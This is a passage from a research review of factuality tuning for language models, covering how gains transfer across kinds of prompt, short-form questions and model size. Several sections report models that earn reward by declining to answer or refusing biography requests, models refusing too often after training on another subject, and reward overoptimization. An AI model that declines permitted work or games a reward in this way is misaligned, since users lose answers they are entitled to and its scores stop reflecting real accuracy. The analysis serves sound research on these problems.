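| RSO | +5.5 | +1.8 | +3.5 | +1.8 |
| IPO | +3.6 | +3.9 | −3.6 | −1.0 |
| KTO | +0.8 | +0.9 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Average | +4.4 | +2.1 | +2.0 | +1.3 |

FAVA precision rose in nine of the ten runs, by 0.1 to 3.9 points, and fell in one. The average gain across all ten runs was 3.2 points on biographies and 1.7 on FAVA, so about half carried over. The relative reductions shrink much more. DPO cut Llama-2's error rate by 29% on biographies and 5% on FAVA, and Llama-3's by 41% and 10%. As in the tests on obscure people, a higher starting error rate shrinks the relative figure. Untuned Llama-2 and Llama-3 got 40% and 31% of claims wrong on FAVA, against 18% and 14% on biographies. Relative reductions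 therefore make transfer look worse than point gains do.

None of the ten FAVA changes exceeds the 4-point margin for 100 prompts, and the margin is probably wider for requests as mixed as these. Nine of the ten changes are increases, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the five runs for each model share a baseline. If the untuned model scored slightly low by chance on its one evaluation, all five differences would be too high.

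Yuan and colleagues summarize their out-of-domain results as minimal increases or decreases, with a maximum drop of 8.47%. That figure matches the fall in Llama-3's average over four tests, from 78.18 to 69.71, after training with RSO. The entire drop comes from the two short-question tests, and the model improved on the other two, biographies and FAVA. For long answers, "increases minimally" is a fair summary, and "decreases" describes only the IPO run on Llama-3, which also got worse on biographies.

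### Did the training change too little, or teach the wrong thing?

Yuan and colleagues consider two explanations for the weak transfer. The first, under-alignment, is that training hardly changed the model's behaviour outside biographies, so it answers unfamiliar requests much as it did before. The second, over-alignment, is that the model learned spurious features, which accompany accurate answers in the training pairs but have nothing to do with facts. For example, a model that had learned to be vague might respond to a question about Einstein's contributions with "his insights are unparalleled". Under-alignment calls for training that conveys more about individual facts, while over-alignment calls for cleaner pairs or a different learning process.

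To decide between these explanations, they measured how much tuning had changed the model's choice of words. At each position in the tuned model's answer, they gave the untuned model the same preceding text and checked whether both models ranked the same token first. If not, the token counted as shifted. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, shifted tokens were almost three times as common in biographies as in FAVA answers, so they concluded that under-alignment was the more likely cause.

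If tuning barely changes how a model responds to FAVA prompts, its FAVA score should change little. The size of the gains is consistent with this. With DPO, Llama-2 improved 2.6 times as much on biographies as on FAVA, close to the ratio of shifted tokens between the two.

But the measure counts every shifted token equally, so replacing one stock phrase with another can count twenty times as much as correcting a birth year. Under either explanation, training only on biographies should change biographies most, so a threefold difference doesn't show which explanation is right. I'd want to know whether the shifted tokens in FAVA answers were names and dates or filler and hedges.

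The count can also understate a change, since an answer can end up very different with only a few shifted tokens. The untuned model always receives the tuned model's text, so it may predict every token that follows an early change of direction.

Yuan and colleagues also tested neither Llama-3, the model that got worse on FAVA, nor short questions, where the declines were sharpest. Llama-2 improved on FAVA with all five losses, so there was no failure to explain there. On questions with a false premise, Llama-3's accuracy fell by up to 36 points after tuning, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that tuning barely changed its behaviour. Yuan and colleagues' evidence makes under-alignment plausible for Llama-2's long answers, but it doesn't exclude spurious learning, and the two could easily occur together.

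To fix this, they added the single-fact pairs described earlier. They report an average gain of 3.45% over the four tests, but calculating it from their printed averages gives 4.1 points. With all five losses, the extra pairs raised Llama-2's precision on FAVA (by 2.4 points on average) and lowered Llama-3's (by 2.7). The net effect on open-ended answers is about zero, and the average gain comes mostly from short questions. If the only problem had been that the original pairs contained too little about individual facts, the extra pairs should have helped both models.

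Another of their experiments suggests the same thing. When they trained Llama-2 with DPO, pairs with a moderate gap in FActScore led to better results on the out-of-domain tests than pairs with the widest gap, even though the widest-gap pairs should give the clearest signal about accuracy.

### From mixed questions to biographies

The third study tested transfer in the opposite direction, from varied questions to biographies. Gu and colleagues tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct models on ANAH questions and tested them on 183 biography requests from the benchmark of Min and colleagues. The cuts in error rate were calculated from the reported results.

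| Model | FActScore on biographies | Cut in error rate | Gain in points | Gain on ANAH questions, also by FActScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned chat model | 30.3% | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| FactTune, rerun on ANAH questions | 38.0% | 11% | 7.7 | 3.2 |
| Mask-DPO | 39.4% | 13% | 9.1 | 6.1 |

Both gains are well above the margin of error of about 3 points for 183 people, so this is the strongest evidence of transfer in the three studies. Mask-DPO's 1.4-point lead over FactTune is within that margin, so masking out the misleading sentences may do little for biographies. Most of the transfer seems to come from ordinary preference tuning on varied questions. Mask-DPO also shortened the biographies by 43% (calculated), which may account for part of its gain.

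Both models' measured gains were larger on biographies than on the kind of question they trained on, the reverse of what the other two studies found. The evaluator is a likely reason, since FActScore probably understates any real improvement on ANAH questions, as discussed earlier. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the models actually improved more on biographies.

Biographies are also not a wholly new subject for these models. *ANAH* (Ji, Gu and colleagues, 2024) drew its topics from four categories: celebrities, events, locations and things. One sample question is about the Persian scholar Omar Khayyam's contributions to mathematics. *ANAH-v2* (Gu, Ji and colleagues, 2024) kept the same categories when it expanded the dataset to about 3,200 topics, and the Mask-DPO questions come from that larger set. The Mask-DPO paper reports no overlap between the biography test and the training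 set, but it doesn't give the share of training topics that are people.

ANAH questions usually ask about one aspect of a topic, while the test asks for a full biography. Ji and colleagues also favoured topics that appear often in books, whereas the test includes many obscure people. The result is therefore best read as transfer from questions about famous people and many other topics to full biographies of people of varying fame. That transfer is still useful to developers. Kang and colleagues gained 8.6 points on the same 183 people by training Llama-2-7B-Chat directly on biographies, so a broad training set may do about as well as one made up of biographies, although the models and evaluators differ.

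### Topics near to and far from the test

Gu and colleagues propose an explanation for why tuning on some topics helps with others. They represent a model's knowledge as a graph of topics, where two topics are close together if the model tends to confuse them. On this view, the model makes a false statement when its answer about one topic drifts into facts about a neighbouring topic, such as when a biography of one jazz pianist lists another pianist's albums. Preference tuning on a topic makes that drift rarer. They assume that drift is about equally likely in both directions, so tuning on one topic should also reduce errors on its neighbours, with less benefit for more distant topics.

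To test this, they represented each topic as a vector taken from the model's last hidden layer and grouped the training topics by their nearest test topic. They divided each cluster into a near group and a far group, merged the near groups into one training set and the far groups into another, and tuned a separate model on each. They repeated the procedure with vectors from a different language model and from an OpenAI embedding model, and split the topics at random as a control. The scores are ANAH-v2 precision on the ANAH test questions.

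| Tuned model | Source of the topic vectors | Far group | Near group | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B itself | 68.9% | 73.4% | 4.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | InternLM2-7B | 69.0% | 69.2% | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | OpenAI | 71.3% | 72.2% | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Random split | 70.6% | 71.1% | 0.6 |
| InternLM2-7B | InternLM2-7B itself | 65.0% | 67.4% | 2.4 |
| InternLM2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | 64.3% | 65.0% | 0.7 |
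| InternLM2-7B | OpenAI | 65.6% | 66.8% | 1.3 |
| InternLM2-7B | Random split | 64.8% | 65.6% | 0.8 |

The near group did better every time, and its lead was largest when the vectors came from the model being tuned. Gu and colleagues take this as evidence that the graph exists and that each model has its own.

The differences are small compared with the noise, though. Llama's six runs that didn't use its own vectors range from 69.0% to 72.2%, so changing the training topics in a way that shouldn't matter much can move the score by about 3 points. InternLM2's 2.4-point difference is within that variation, and Llama's 4.5-point difference is slightly outside it. One random split per model is also too few to show how large a gap chance can produce.

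A check in the appendix raises more doubt. When the researchers grouped the training data by question vectors instead of topic vectors, the near group led by only 0.2 points. They conclude that the graph consists of topics, not questions. But a question about the hei-tiki names the hei-tiki, so questions close to a test question should often concern nearby topics, and some of the topic effect should have remained.

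Even if the 4.5-point difference is real, most of the improvement on this test doesn't depend on how close the training topics are. The untuned Llama scored 49.2%, and tuning on the far group alone raised its score by about 20 points, four-fifths of the gain from the near group. A general change in how the model answers would explain this better than a graph of neighbours. That change could be a real gain in caution or the reward overoptimization discussed earlier.

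As a more direct measurement, they also took 200 training pairs and compared the vectors of the names and things mentioned in each answer with the vector of its topic, before and after tuning. The average distance fell by 1.97 for preferred answers and rose by 4.09 for rejected ones. This fits the theory, but some change like this is unsurprising because DPO is designed to raise the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. The measurement also covers only topics the model trained on, while the theory's distinctive prediction is about the neighbours it didn't train on. A cleaner test would be to remove every person from the ANAH training set and measure how much of the biography gain remained.

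### What carries over in supervised fine-tuning

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) gives some idea of what a general change might look like, though it used supervised fine-tuning without preference pairs. The researchers sampled answers from a chat model, split them into claims and deleted the claims that a filter rejected. The best filter was a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations to predict whether a claim is true. A language model then merged the remaining claims into a new answer for training. If no claims remained, a refusal message replaced the answer.

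Each model was trained on one of three subjects (biographies, plots of books and films, and medical terms) and tested on all three. These are the precisions, in percent, for Llama-2-7B-Chat with the internal filter.

| Test subject | Untuned | Trained on the same subject | Trained on another subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies | 31.6 | 65.9 | 55.2 (plots), 49.2 (medical terms) |
| Plots | 47.4 | 59.2 | 53.2 (biographies), 46.4 (medical terms) |
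| Medical terms | 33.2 | 65.1 | 49.2 (biographies), 45.2 (plots) |

Training on another subject raised precision in five of these six cases, and in all six for the other model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Where precision rose, the gain was between 38% and 83% of the same-subject gain (calculated), which is at least as much as in the preference-tuning studies. Each result is an average of three training runs, so run-to-run noise is a smaller concern here.

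The gain came with shorter answers and often with refusals. The untuned Llama-2 wrote about 78 claims per biography and never refused. After training on plots, it refused 45% of biography requests and wrote about 11 claims per biography in the rest. After training on medical terms, it refused 32% and wrote about 9. Training on biographies themselves led it to refuse only 12%, so models trained on another subject seem to refuse too often. The model trained on biographies refused no medical requests, but its medical answers still shrank from 68 claims to 28.

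Shorter answers alone account for some of the improvement. In same-subject tests, *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* also trained on claims kept at random, which raised Llama-2's biography precision from 31.6% to 42.2%, about a third of the gain from the internal filter. The paper has no random control for the cross-subject tests, so it is unclear how much of the transferred gain comes from better judgment about facts and how much from a general tendency to say less.

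## Transfer to short factual questions

A model writing a biography can leave out facts it is unsure of, such as a birth year, and write about others instead, which raises its factual precision. When the question is "When was she born?", the model can only name a year or decline. Training on long answers might therefore do little for short ones, and most of the evidence supports this. Models tuned on long answers usually got about as many short questions right as before, or fewer. When they gave fewer wrong answers, it was mainly because they declined more often.

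Many studies of long answers don't test whether the gains carry over to short factual questions. Chen and colleagues evaluated their reinforcement-learning method on six sets of prompts, and *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used four, all of them long-form.

### Entity questions and false premises

Yuan and colleagues tuned two chat models on biographies of popular people and also gave them two short-form tests. KUQA has 946 questions about particular people and things that can be answered in a phrase, such as "What languages did Mila Kunis speak as a child?" FPQA has 986 questions with a false premise. One asks why Albert Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics, but Niels Bohr won that prize and Einstein won the 1921 one. The table gives accuracy in percent.

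| Training loss | Llama-2, KUQA | Llama-3, KUQA | Llama-2, FPQA | Llama-3, FPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (untuned) | 68.1 | 74.3 | 23.0 | 82.9 |
| DPO | 65.1 | 70.2 | 36.2 | 56.0 |
| CPO | 67.4 | 67.2 | 34.5 | 59.9 |
| RSO | 65.1 | 70.8 | 35.8 | 47.3 |
| IPO | 64.7 | 56.2 | 37.0 | 85.8 |
| KTO | 60.9 | 74.0 | 44.0 | 65.9 |

KUQA accuracy fell in all ten runs, by 5 points on average (calculated). With this many questions, the margin of error for the difference between two independent scores is about 4 points, and only three of the ten drops are clearly larger. The five runs for each model also share a baseline, so one unusually high baseline score could exaggerate all five drops. The experiment mentioned earlier, in which Yuan and colleagues varied the number of biography pairs for Llama-2, provides better evidence. The model's KUQA accuracy dropped sharply as the number of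 pairs rose, which a lucky baseline wouldn't explain.

The FPQA changes are much larger and go in opposite directions. Llama-2 improved with all five losses, while Llama-3 got worse with four of them. The same DPO recipe raised Llama-2's score by 13 points and lowered Llama-3's by 27. Training on biographies of famous people, which contain no questions with false premises, could weaken Llama-3's tendency to correct the user. That wouldn't explain why Llama-2 improved, though, and no single account of what the training taught easily fits both models.

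The 8.47% maximum drop discussed earlier is based on the average over the four tests. Some drops on single tests were larger, the largest being 36 points on FPQA and 18 on KUQA. A rise in the average can also mislead. Llama-2's average rose from 58.4 to 62.8 after DPO, but three-quarters of that rise came from FPQA (calculated), and its KUQA accuracy fell by 3 points.

### Adding short questions to the training pairs

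Yuan and colleagues then added short question-and-answer pairs to the biography pairs. They used questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, that were about the celebrities in the training data and that the model answered correctly only some of the time. Each pair matched a right answer with a wrong one. They compared these pairs with the true-or-false pairs described earlier. The table gives the average change over the ten runs, in points, relative to training on biography pairs alone (all calculated).

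| Pairs added | KUQA | FPQA | FAVA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivia answers | +9.8 | −11.3 | −0.4 |
| True-or-false verdicts | +6.2 | +10.1 | −0.1 |

Both models beat their untuned versions on KUQA under every loss when tuned on trivia pairs. Yuan and colleagues conclude that trivia pairs improve short answers more than verdict pairs do, but improve long answers less. The KUQA results support the claim about short answers. The claim about long answers has weaker support, because on FAVA the trivia pairs did worse than the verdict pairs for Llama-2 but better for Llama-3.

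The two kinds of pair differ most on false premises. Trivia pairs lowered FPQA accuracy in all ten runs, while verdict pairs raised it in seven, including all five for Llama-3. This is probably because the preferred reply in a trivia pair always answers the question, while the preferred verdict is sometimes "false". Short-form training can teach a model to give more correct answers, but also to answer questions it should challenge.

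### FLAME on TruthfulQA

Lin and colleagues tested the FLAME models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They scored the answers with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure word overlap with reference answers. BLEU depends mostly on how much of the answer appears in the reference, while ROUGE depends more on how much of the reference appears in the answer. On TruthfulQA, such scores are normally the overlap with true references minus the overlap with false ones. The reported values are close to zero, which suggests that Lin and colleagues did the same.

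| Llama-2 70B model | BLEU | ROUGE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-Chat | 0.21 | 1.16 |
| SFT model | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| SFT model + factuality-only DPO | 0.30 | 1.12 |
| SFT model + standard DPO | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| SFT model + both kinds of pair | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Factuality-aware SFT model + standard DPO | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| FLAME | 0.20 | 0.96 |

Factuality-only DPO lowered BLEU and raised ROUGE, so the test doesn't show whether DPO made the SFT model more truthful. Lin and colleagues think the two scores diverge because SFT models write shorter answers than DPO-tuned ones. A longer answer is more likely to include the reference's words, but it also has more words that aren't in the reference.

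The comparison between standard DPO and DPO with both instruction and factuality pairs is cleaner, because the two models' answers had nearly the same average length on Alpaca Eval (1,470 and 1,474). Adding factuality pairs raised both BLEU and ROUGE, and FLAME also scored higher on both than its counterpart without factuality pairs. This is some evidence that factuality pairs make a model more truthful than instruction pairs alone do.

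This evidence is weak because the differences are under one point on scales that usually run to 100, and overlap scores don't measure accuracy. For example, Llama-2-Chat has the highest ROUGE score in the table but the lowest precision on biographies. Also, TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats popular errors, which is a different skill from recalling an obscure date.

### Short questions with and without the option to decline

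*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of DPO on ranked pairs. The researchers tuned two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, on real user requests from chat logs that called for checkable facts. For DPO, they sampled eight answers per request, scored them with VeriScore, and paired the two with the widest gap in precision, but only when their lengths differed by less than 10%, so the model couldn't learn that shorter is better.

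They also tried reinforcement learning with a binary reward, in which an answer earns 1 if a checker finds nothing in it that contradicts retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. An answer of "I don't know" also earns 1 because it contradicts nothing.

The short-form tests were PopQA, which has questions about people and things, and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. Chen, Asai and colleagues ran each test twice, first allowing the model to say "I don't know" and then requiring its best guess. All figures are percentages.

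| Model | Long-form error rate | PopQA, wrong when allowed to decline | PopQA, right when forced | GPQA, wrong when allowed to decline | GPQA, right when forced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 61.9 | 71.2 | 20.2 | 50.0 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, DPO | 53.4 | 65.2 | 18.6 | 49.1 | 47.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, binary reward | 37.5 | 26.8 | 20.6 | 28.3 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, untuned | 66.2 | 82.2 | 16.4 | 55.1 | 44.2 |
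| Qwen3-4B, DPO | 58.7 | 82.6 | 15.8 | 54.5 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, binary reward | 37.7 | 46.6 | 16.4 | 37.3 | 42.6 |

DPO cut the long-form error rate by 14% for the larger model and 11% for the smaller one (calculated). On short questions, it cut wrong answers by 6% and 0.3%, respectively. When the models had to answer, DPO lowered accuracy in all four comparisons, by 0.2 to 1.6 points, though these losses may be noise.

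The binary reward cut wrong answers much more, almost entirely because the model declined to answer. After training, Qwen3-8B declined 55% of PopQA questions. Per 100 questions, it gave about 44 fewer wrong answers and 2 fewer right ones (calculated), and its forced-choice accuracy hardly changed. Declining was useful because the model mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22% to 40%.

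In their abstract, Chen, Asai and colleagues report 44.4% fewer incorrect answers on PopQA and 21.7% fewer on GPQA. These figures are differences in percentage points, and the relative reductions are 62% and 43% (calculated). The 39.3% reduction they report for long answers in the same abstract is relative.

### Training on short and long answers together

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (December 2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on short-form and long-form questions at once. The short-form data combined TriviaQA questions with maths problems, a quarter of which had no answer. The long-form data combined questions about a supplied document with open-ended questions that a language model had rewritten from TriviaQA.

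For a short question, the reward is 1 for the right answer, 0.1 for declining, 0 for a wrong answer and −0.2 for a reply in the wrong format. A model that is right with probability $p$ gets an average reward of $p$ for answering, so answering has a higher expected reward than declining whenever $p$ is above 10%. For a long answer, the reward is 1 if every claim is correct and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for bad formatting and up to 0.2 for giving little information.

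The table shows the version they chose, in which the model also summarizes its reasoning for the checker. Each long-form figure is pooled precision on 100 prompts.

| Measure | MiMo-7B | Qwen3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA, right | 36.5% → 45.9% | 33.7% → 45.4% |
| TriviaQA, wrong | 61.5% → 27.9% | 65.9% → 28.9% |
| SimpleQA, right | 1.9% → 2.2% | 2.7% → 1.8% |
| SimpleQA, wrong | 51.1% → 14.2% | 70.6% → 13.0% |
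| Biographies, correct claims | 19.1% → 27.2% | 28.7% → 75.7% |
| LongFact, correct claims | 84.7% → 91.2% | 89.9% → 97.3% |

Both long and short answers improved, though the long ones also became shorter. The only gains in correct short answers were on TriviaQA, which supplied much of the training data. On SimpleQA, a set of hard questions with one short answer each, the models declined more often but got no better at answering. This is expected from the reward, because before training the models were right on about 4% of the SimpleQA questions they attempted and more than a third of the TriviaQA ones (calculated). Declining therefore usually gave a higher reward on SimpleQA, while answering usually did on TriviaQA.

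Every run trained on both short questions and long-form answers, so the study can't show whether training on one improved the other. Wang, Yang and colleagues say that the caution learned from short questions carried over to long ones, and cite a human evaluation in which Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of biography requests and MiMo-7B about 20%. But the models could have learned to refuse directly from the long-form reward. The study's evaluation counts a refusal with no claims as fully correct, and if the training reward did the same, refusing to write a biography would earn a reward of about 0.8.

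In another of their experiments, they included an instruction to say "I don't know" in half the training prompts and removed it from all the test prompts. Accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. Since the model stopped declining when one sentence was missing from the prompt, its caution seems unlikely to carry over by itself to a different kind of request.

The 75.7% for biographies is also sensitive to how the model was trained. The version of Qwen3-4B trained without the reasoning summaries scored 52.2% on the same test, although the two versions gave almost the same share of fully correct answers.

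### From short questions to long answers

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MR-Align*, trained only on short questions from NQ-Open (questions people typed into Google) and SciQ (school science). They used KTO and their own variant, MR-Align, which gives extra weight to reasoning steps that tend to precede right answers.

On LongFact, plain KTO lowered the F1 score by 0.4 points for Qwen3-8B and raised it by 0.9 for Qwen3-4B, while MR-Align raised it by 2.2 and 1.3 points, respectively (calculated). A third model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, gained 7 to 9 points, but its answers grew from 5 claims to about 15. Because F1 rewards length, that gain is weak evidence of better accuracy. On SimpleQA, none of the three models scored above 5.2% before or after training.

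Amatya and colleagues found worse results when the training reward suited only short answers. KnowRL, one of the five methods they compared, gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, which implies that a model gains from answering only if its answer is more than two-thirds likely to be right. On long prompts, KnowRL's answers became long and imprecise. FAITH was trained on short reference answers from question sets, and its reward model accepts any reply that appears within the reference answer. Both features encourage the very short replies to long prompts mentioned earlier.

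None of the five methods, including the three that train on long answers, beat the untuned model by a significant margin on SimpleQA or TruthfulQA. Chen and colleagues' method, which rewards precision in long answers, lost about 18 points on TruthfulQA. The small training budgets mentioned earlier may explain the lack of gains, but they don't explain a loss of that size.

Amatya and colleagues also checked KnowRL's published gain on SimpleQA. The released model's score rose from 2.0 to 5.7, but the model declined most of the questions, and the metric excludes those.

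### Why short answers gain so little

Chen, Asai and colleagues provide the best support for the idea that long-form gains come largely from choosing which claims to make. In their forced-choice results, where the question fixes the claim and the model can't decline, DPO brings no improvement.

Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) offer a second reason in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*. They asked 16 untuned models 3,000 factual questions one at a time, then asked the same questions in groups of five, with each group in a single request. Nearly all the models did better on the separate questions. For 73% to 78% of the facts, the model was either right in both formats or wrong in both. Most of the other facts were ones it got right only when asked separately. In the grouped requests, accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact to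 30% for the fifth.

Some errors in long answers therefore concern facts that the model can supply when asked directly. Tuning could remove those errors without changing any short answer. However, the models tested were not factuality-tuned, and nobody has repeated the test before and after tuning.

Most of the fall in wrong short answers after reinforcement learning comes from models declining to answer. Refusals may also explain part of the KUQA losses, since they normally count as incorrect in accuracy scores. Yuan and colleagues' results table gives only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether a model declined more often or named the wrong person more often.

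The third possible explanation is format: a model trained on paragraphs may become worse at answering with just a short phrase. Consistent with this, adding trivia pairs reversed the KUQA losses. But adding true-or-false verdicts also raised KUQA accuracy in nine of ten runs, even though they give no practice in naming a person or a place. Shared subject matter could also explain the gains, because both kinds of added pair concerned the celebrities in the training biographies, and the KUQA questions may cover some of the same people. Adding trivia pairs about scientific or geographical facts instead would show whether practice with short answers is enough.

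## Effect of model size and amount of training data

Apart from FLAME, every tuning result so far comes from a model with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Tian and colleagues tuned only 7-billion-parameter models and left larger ones to future work. Larger models usually make fewer errors before tuning and may respond differently to it, so a 20% cut in errors at 7 billion parameters doesn't imply a 20% cut at 70 billion.

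A fair test of model size would vary only size. It would use several sizes from one model family, sample each model's preference pairs from its own answers to the same prompts, and score every model on one test set with one evaluator. It would also need more test prompts than most of these studies used, because comparing two gains involves four noisy scores rather than the two needed to measure one gain. With the 15-point spread between answers assumed earlier, detecting a 3-point difference between the gains at two sizes would take about 380 prompts (calculated).

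The closest comparison of model sizes for DPO on ranked answers comes from Chen, Asai and colleagues, who tuned Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with the same recipe and tests. DPO cut the long-form error rate by a relative 11% (7.5 points) for the smaller model and 14% (8.5 points) for the larger. The point gains are practically the same, and a doubling in size is too narrow a range to reveal a trend.

Huang and Chen's results seem to show larger gains in larger models, with error reductions of 10% for Gemma-2B, 15% for Phi-3-Mini and 23% for Llama-3-8B. But these models come from three developers and had different training before the factuality stage, so size may not explain the differences. *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* has the same problem because it compares Phi-3-Mini with Llama-3-8B.

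### FLAME at 7 and 70 billion parameters

Lin and colleagues tested Llama-2 models on the same 183 biographies. Factuality-only DPO cut the error rate by 6% at 7 billion parameters and 4% at 70 billion (our arithmetic). The training recipes differed in ways that could easily have produced this gap, so it is weak evidence that larger models gain less.

The 7B model trained on biographies, so its test was in-domain. The 70B model trained on 3,315 factuality pairs from general requests, so biographies were only one of many kinds of prompt for it. If about half of a gain carries over to a different kind of prompt, as in the results of Yuan and colleagues, biography training might have given the 70B model a gain of nearly 5 points instead of 2.4. That would be an error reduction of roughly 9%, which would put the larger model ahead.

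The supervised stage also differed. The 7B model was trained on its own biographies and lost about 1 point of precision, while the 70B model was trained on human-written answers and lost 8. The 70B model therefore had recently acquired errors that the preference stage could remove, which should have made its gain larger. These two biases act in opposite directions, and the published scores are not enough to measure either. The gains of 3.7 and 2.4 points differ by far less than the margin of about 4 points for such a comparison (calculated).

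Amatya and colleagues also ran FLAME at two sizes. Their retrained 70B model reached 54.2% on biographies, above the published 47.9%. Their 8B version scored 33.8%, below the untuned chat model's 35.1%. The 8B run used a different evaluator and trained only a small add-on to the weights, so comparing the two runs reveals little about the effect of size.

In FLAME, model size had a large effect on scores without tuning. With example biographies in the prompt, the pretrained 7B model scored 39.1% and the 70B model 53.1%, so the 70B model's error rate was 23% lower (calculated). This reduction is several times the effect of factuality-only DPO at either size.

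Gu and colleagues provide a similar comparison for Llama-3.1. On biographies, the untuned 8B model scored 30.3% in precision and the untuned 70B model 40.5%. Mask-DPO raised the 8B model to 39.4%, nearly closing the gap, but the tuned 8B model wrote about 12 correct claims per biography, compared with 24 for the 70B model.

### One recipe at 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at Baidu trained models of three sizes with the same method, KLCF. It is related to factuality preference tuning but uses reinforcement learning with a mixed reward. A pretrained model first answers each prompt eight times. A verifier checks the claims in these answers against Wikipedia, and the supported claims become a checklist for that prompt. The researchers also use the supported and refuted claims to train a small model that estimates whether a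 claim is true without searching.

During training, an answer earns reward for covering the checklist, getting the covered items right, and making claims that the small model rates as true. Smaller terms reward general quality and penalize excessive length. The model being trained keeps writing new answers, and an answer counts as good if it scores above its group's average. Training ranks answers against one another, as DPO does, but the ranking is not fixed in advance.

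The table shows precision before and after KLCF for Qwen2.5 models, with the cut in error rate, calculated from the precision figures, in brackets. LongWiki consists of questions based on Wikipedia articles, and Factory is a set of difficult prompts checked by people.

| Test | 7B | 14B | 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies | 36.6% → 55.0% (29%) | 46.8% → 61.2% (27%) | 40.0% → 59.3% (32%) |
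| LongWiki | 35.9% → 48.7% (20%) | 43.5% → 55.2% (21%) | 45.3% → 53.2% (14%) |
| LongFact | 60.0% → 67.5% (19%) | 68.5% → 70.4% (6%) | 69.1% → 74.7% (18%) |
| Factory | 26.7% → 30.1% (5%) | 30.2% → 35.0% (7%) | 31.8% → 43.4% (17%) |
| Average cut | 18% | 15% | 20% |

Precision rose in all twelve comparisons, and the average error reduction shows no trend with model size. The paper concludes that the improvement is "consistent regardless of model scale", which is fair in that precision always rose, but the size of the gain is less consistent. The largest model had the smallest error reduction on LongWiki and the largest on Factory.

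Some of this variation comes from the baselines. The untuned 32B model scored 7 points lower on biographies than the untuned 14B model, which is surprising for a larger model from the same family. Had it started at the 14B model's 46.8% and reached the same final score, its error reduction would have been 23% instead of 32% (calculated). The paper also gives the untuned 14B model's precision on Factory as 30.2% in one table and 31.4% in another.

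It is also unclear whether the recipe was adapted to each model. The paper describes the checklists and the small reward model as reusable across model sizes. If the three models shared the same checklists, the 32B model may have been trained towards a checklist of facts that a smaller model knew, which could have limited its improvement.

A bigger limitation is that all three models started as pretrained models prompted with ten examples, which developers would rarely deploy. The ordinary chat version of the 14B model scores 61.1% on biographies with no factuality training, the same as the pretrained model after KLCF, though it covers fewer facts on the other three tests. Applying an adapted version of KLCF to that chat model raised its score to 65.0%, a 10% cut in errors (calculated). The paper doesn't report this result for the 7B or 32B models, so its size comparison doesn't cover chat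 models, the case that matters most to a developer with an existing assistant.

DPO itself was tested only at 14 billion parameters, in a run that started from a reasoning model and used FActScore as the reward. Precision on biographies rose from 48.7% to 53.0%, an 8% cut in errors, and errors on the other three tests fell by 1% to 3% (calculated). These reductions are at the low end of the published range for smaller models.

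The largest model tuned in any of these studies is Llama-2 70B, released in 2023. None of the studies reports a before-and-after figure for a developer's flagship model, so extending the results to current assistants is guesswork.

### Should a larger model gain more?

Zhang and colleagues tested only 7-billion-parameter models but expect their method to work better at 13 and 70 billion, citing evidence that larger models are better at judging their own answers. The forecast is reasonable for confidence-based rankings, where better judgment makes the labels more accurate. It doesn't apply to FActScore rankings, whose accuracy depends on the evaluator.

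Yuan and colleagues use a classification that suggests why the effect of model size is hard to predict in general. They call a claim known if the model always judges it correctly, unknown if it never does, and potentially known if it sometimes does. Training on ranked pairs can help a model most with the potentially known claims.

A larger model turns some unknown claims into potentially known ones, which leaves more room for tuning to help, and some potentially known claims into known ones, which leaves less. The second effect may dominate for celebrities, since a large model already gets most of the facts in a short biography right, while the first may dominate for obscure people. If so, increasing model size could shrink the gain from tuning on one test set and increase it on another, and results from a single test set would be misleading. None of the studies reports gains by both model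 size and the subject's fame.

### More pairs from the same material

Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on different numbers of biography pairs and plotted the results without giving exact scores. As they added pairs, precision on biographies and on FAVA peaked quickly and then barely changed, while accuracy on the short KUQA questions fell sharply. They conclude that a moderate number of pairs is enough and that adding more "might even backfire".

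Lin and colleagues found the same plateau at 70 billion parameters. They built the factuality pairs in different ways and trained the SFT model on each set together with the instruction pairs. The win rate is against standard DPO.

| How the pairs were chosen | Factuality pairs | Biography precision | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best and worst answer to each prompt | 3,315 | 44.9% | 51.7% |
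| Every pair of answers with a large enough gap | 5,126 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Best and worst by a combined factuality and instruction score | 6,340 | 45.1% | 50.1% |

Nearly doubling the number of pairs had a negligible effect, raising precision by 0.2 points and lowering the win rate by 1.6. This is unsurprising because the extra pairs add no new facts. Four answers to a prompt make six possible pairs, and using more of those pairs only recombines answers the model has already produced.

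### Wider gaps between paired answers

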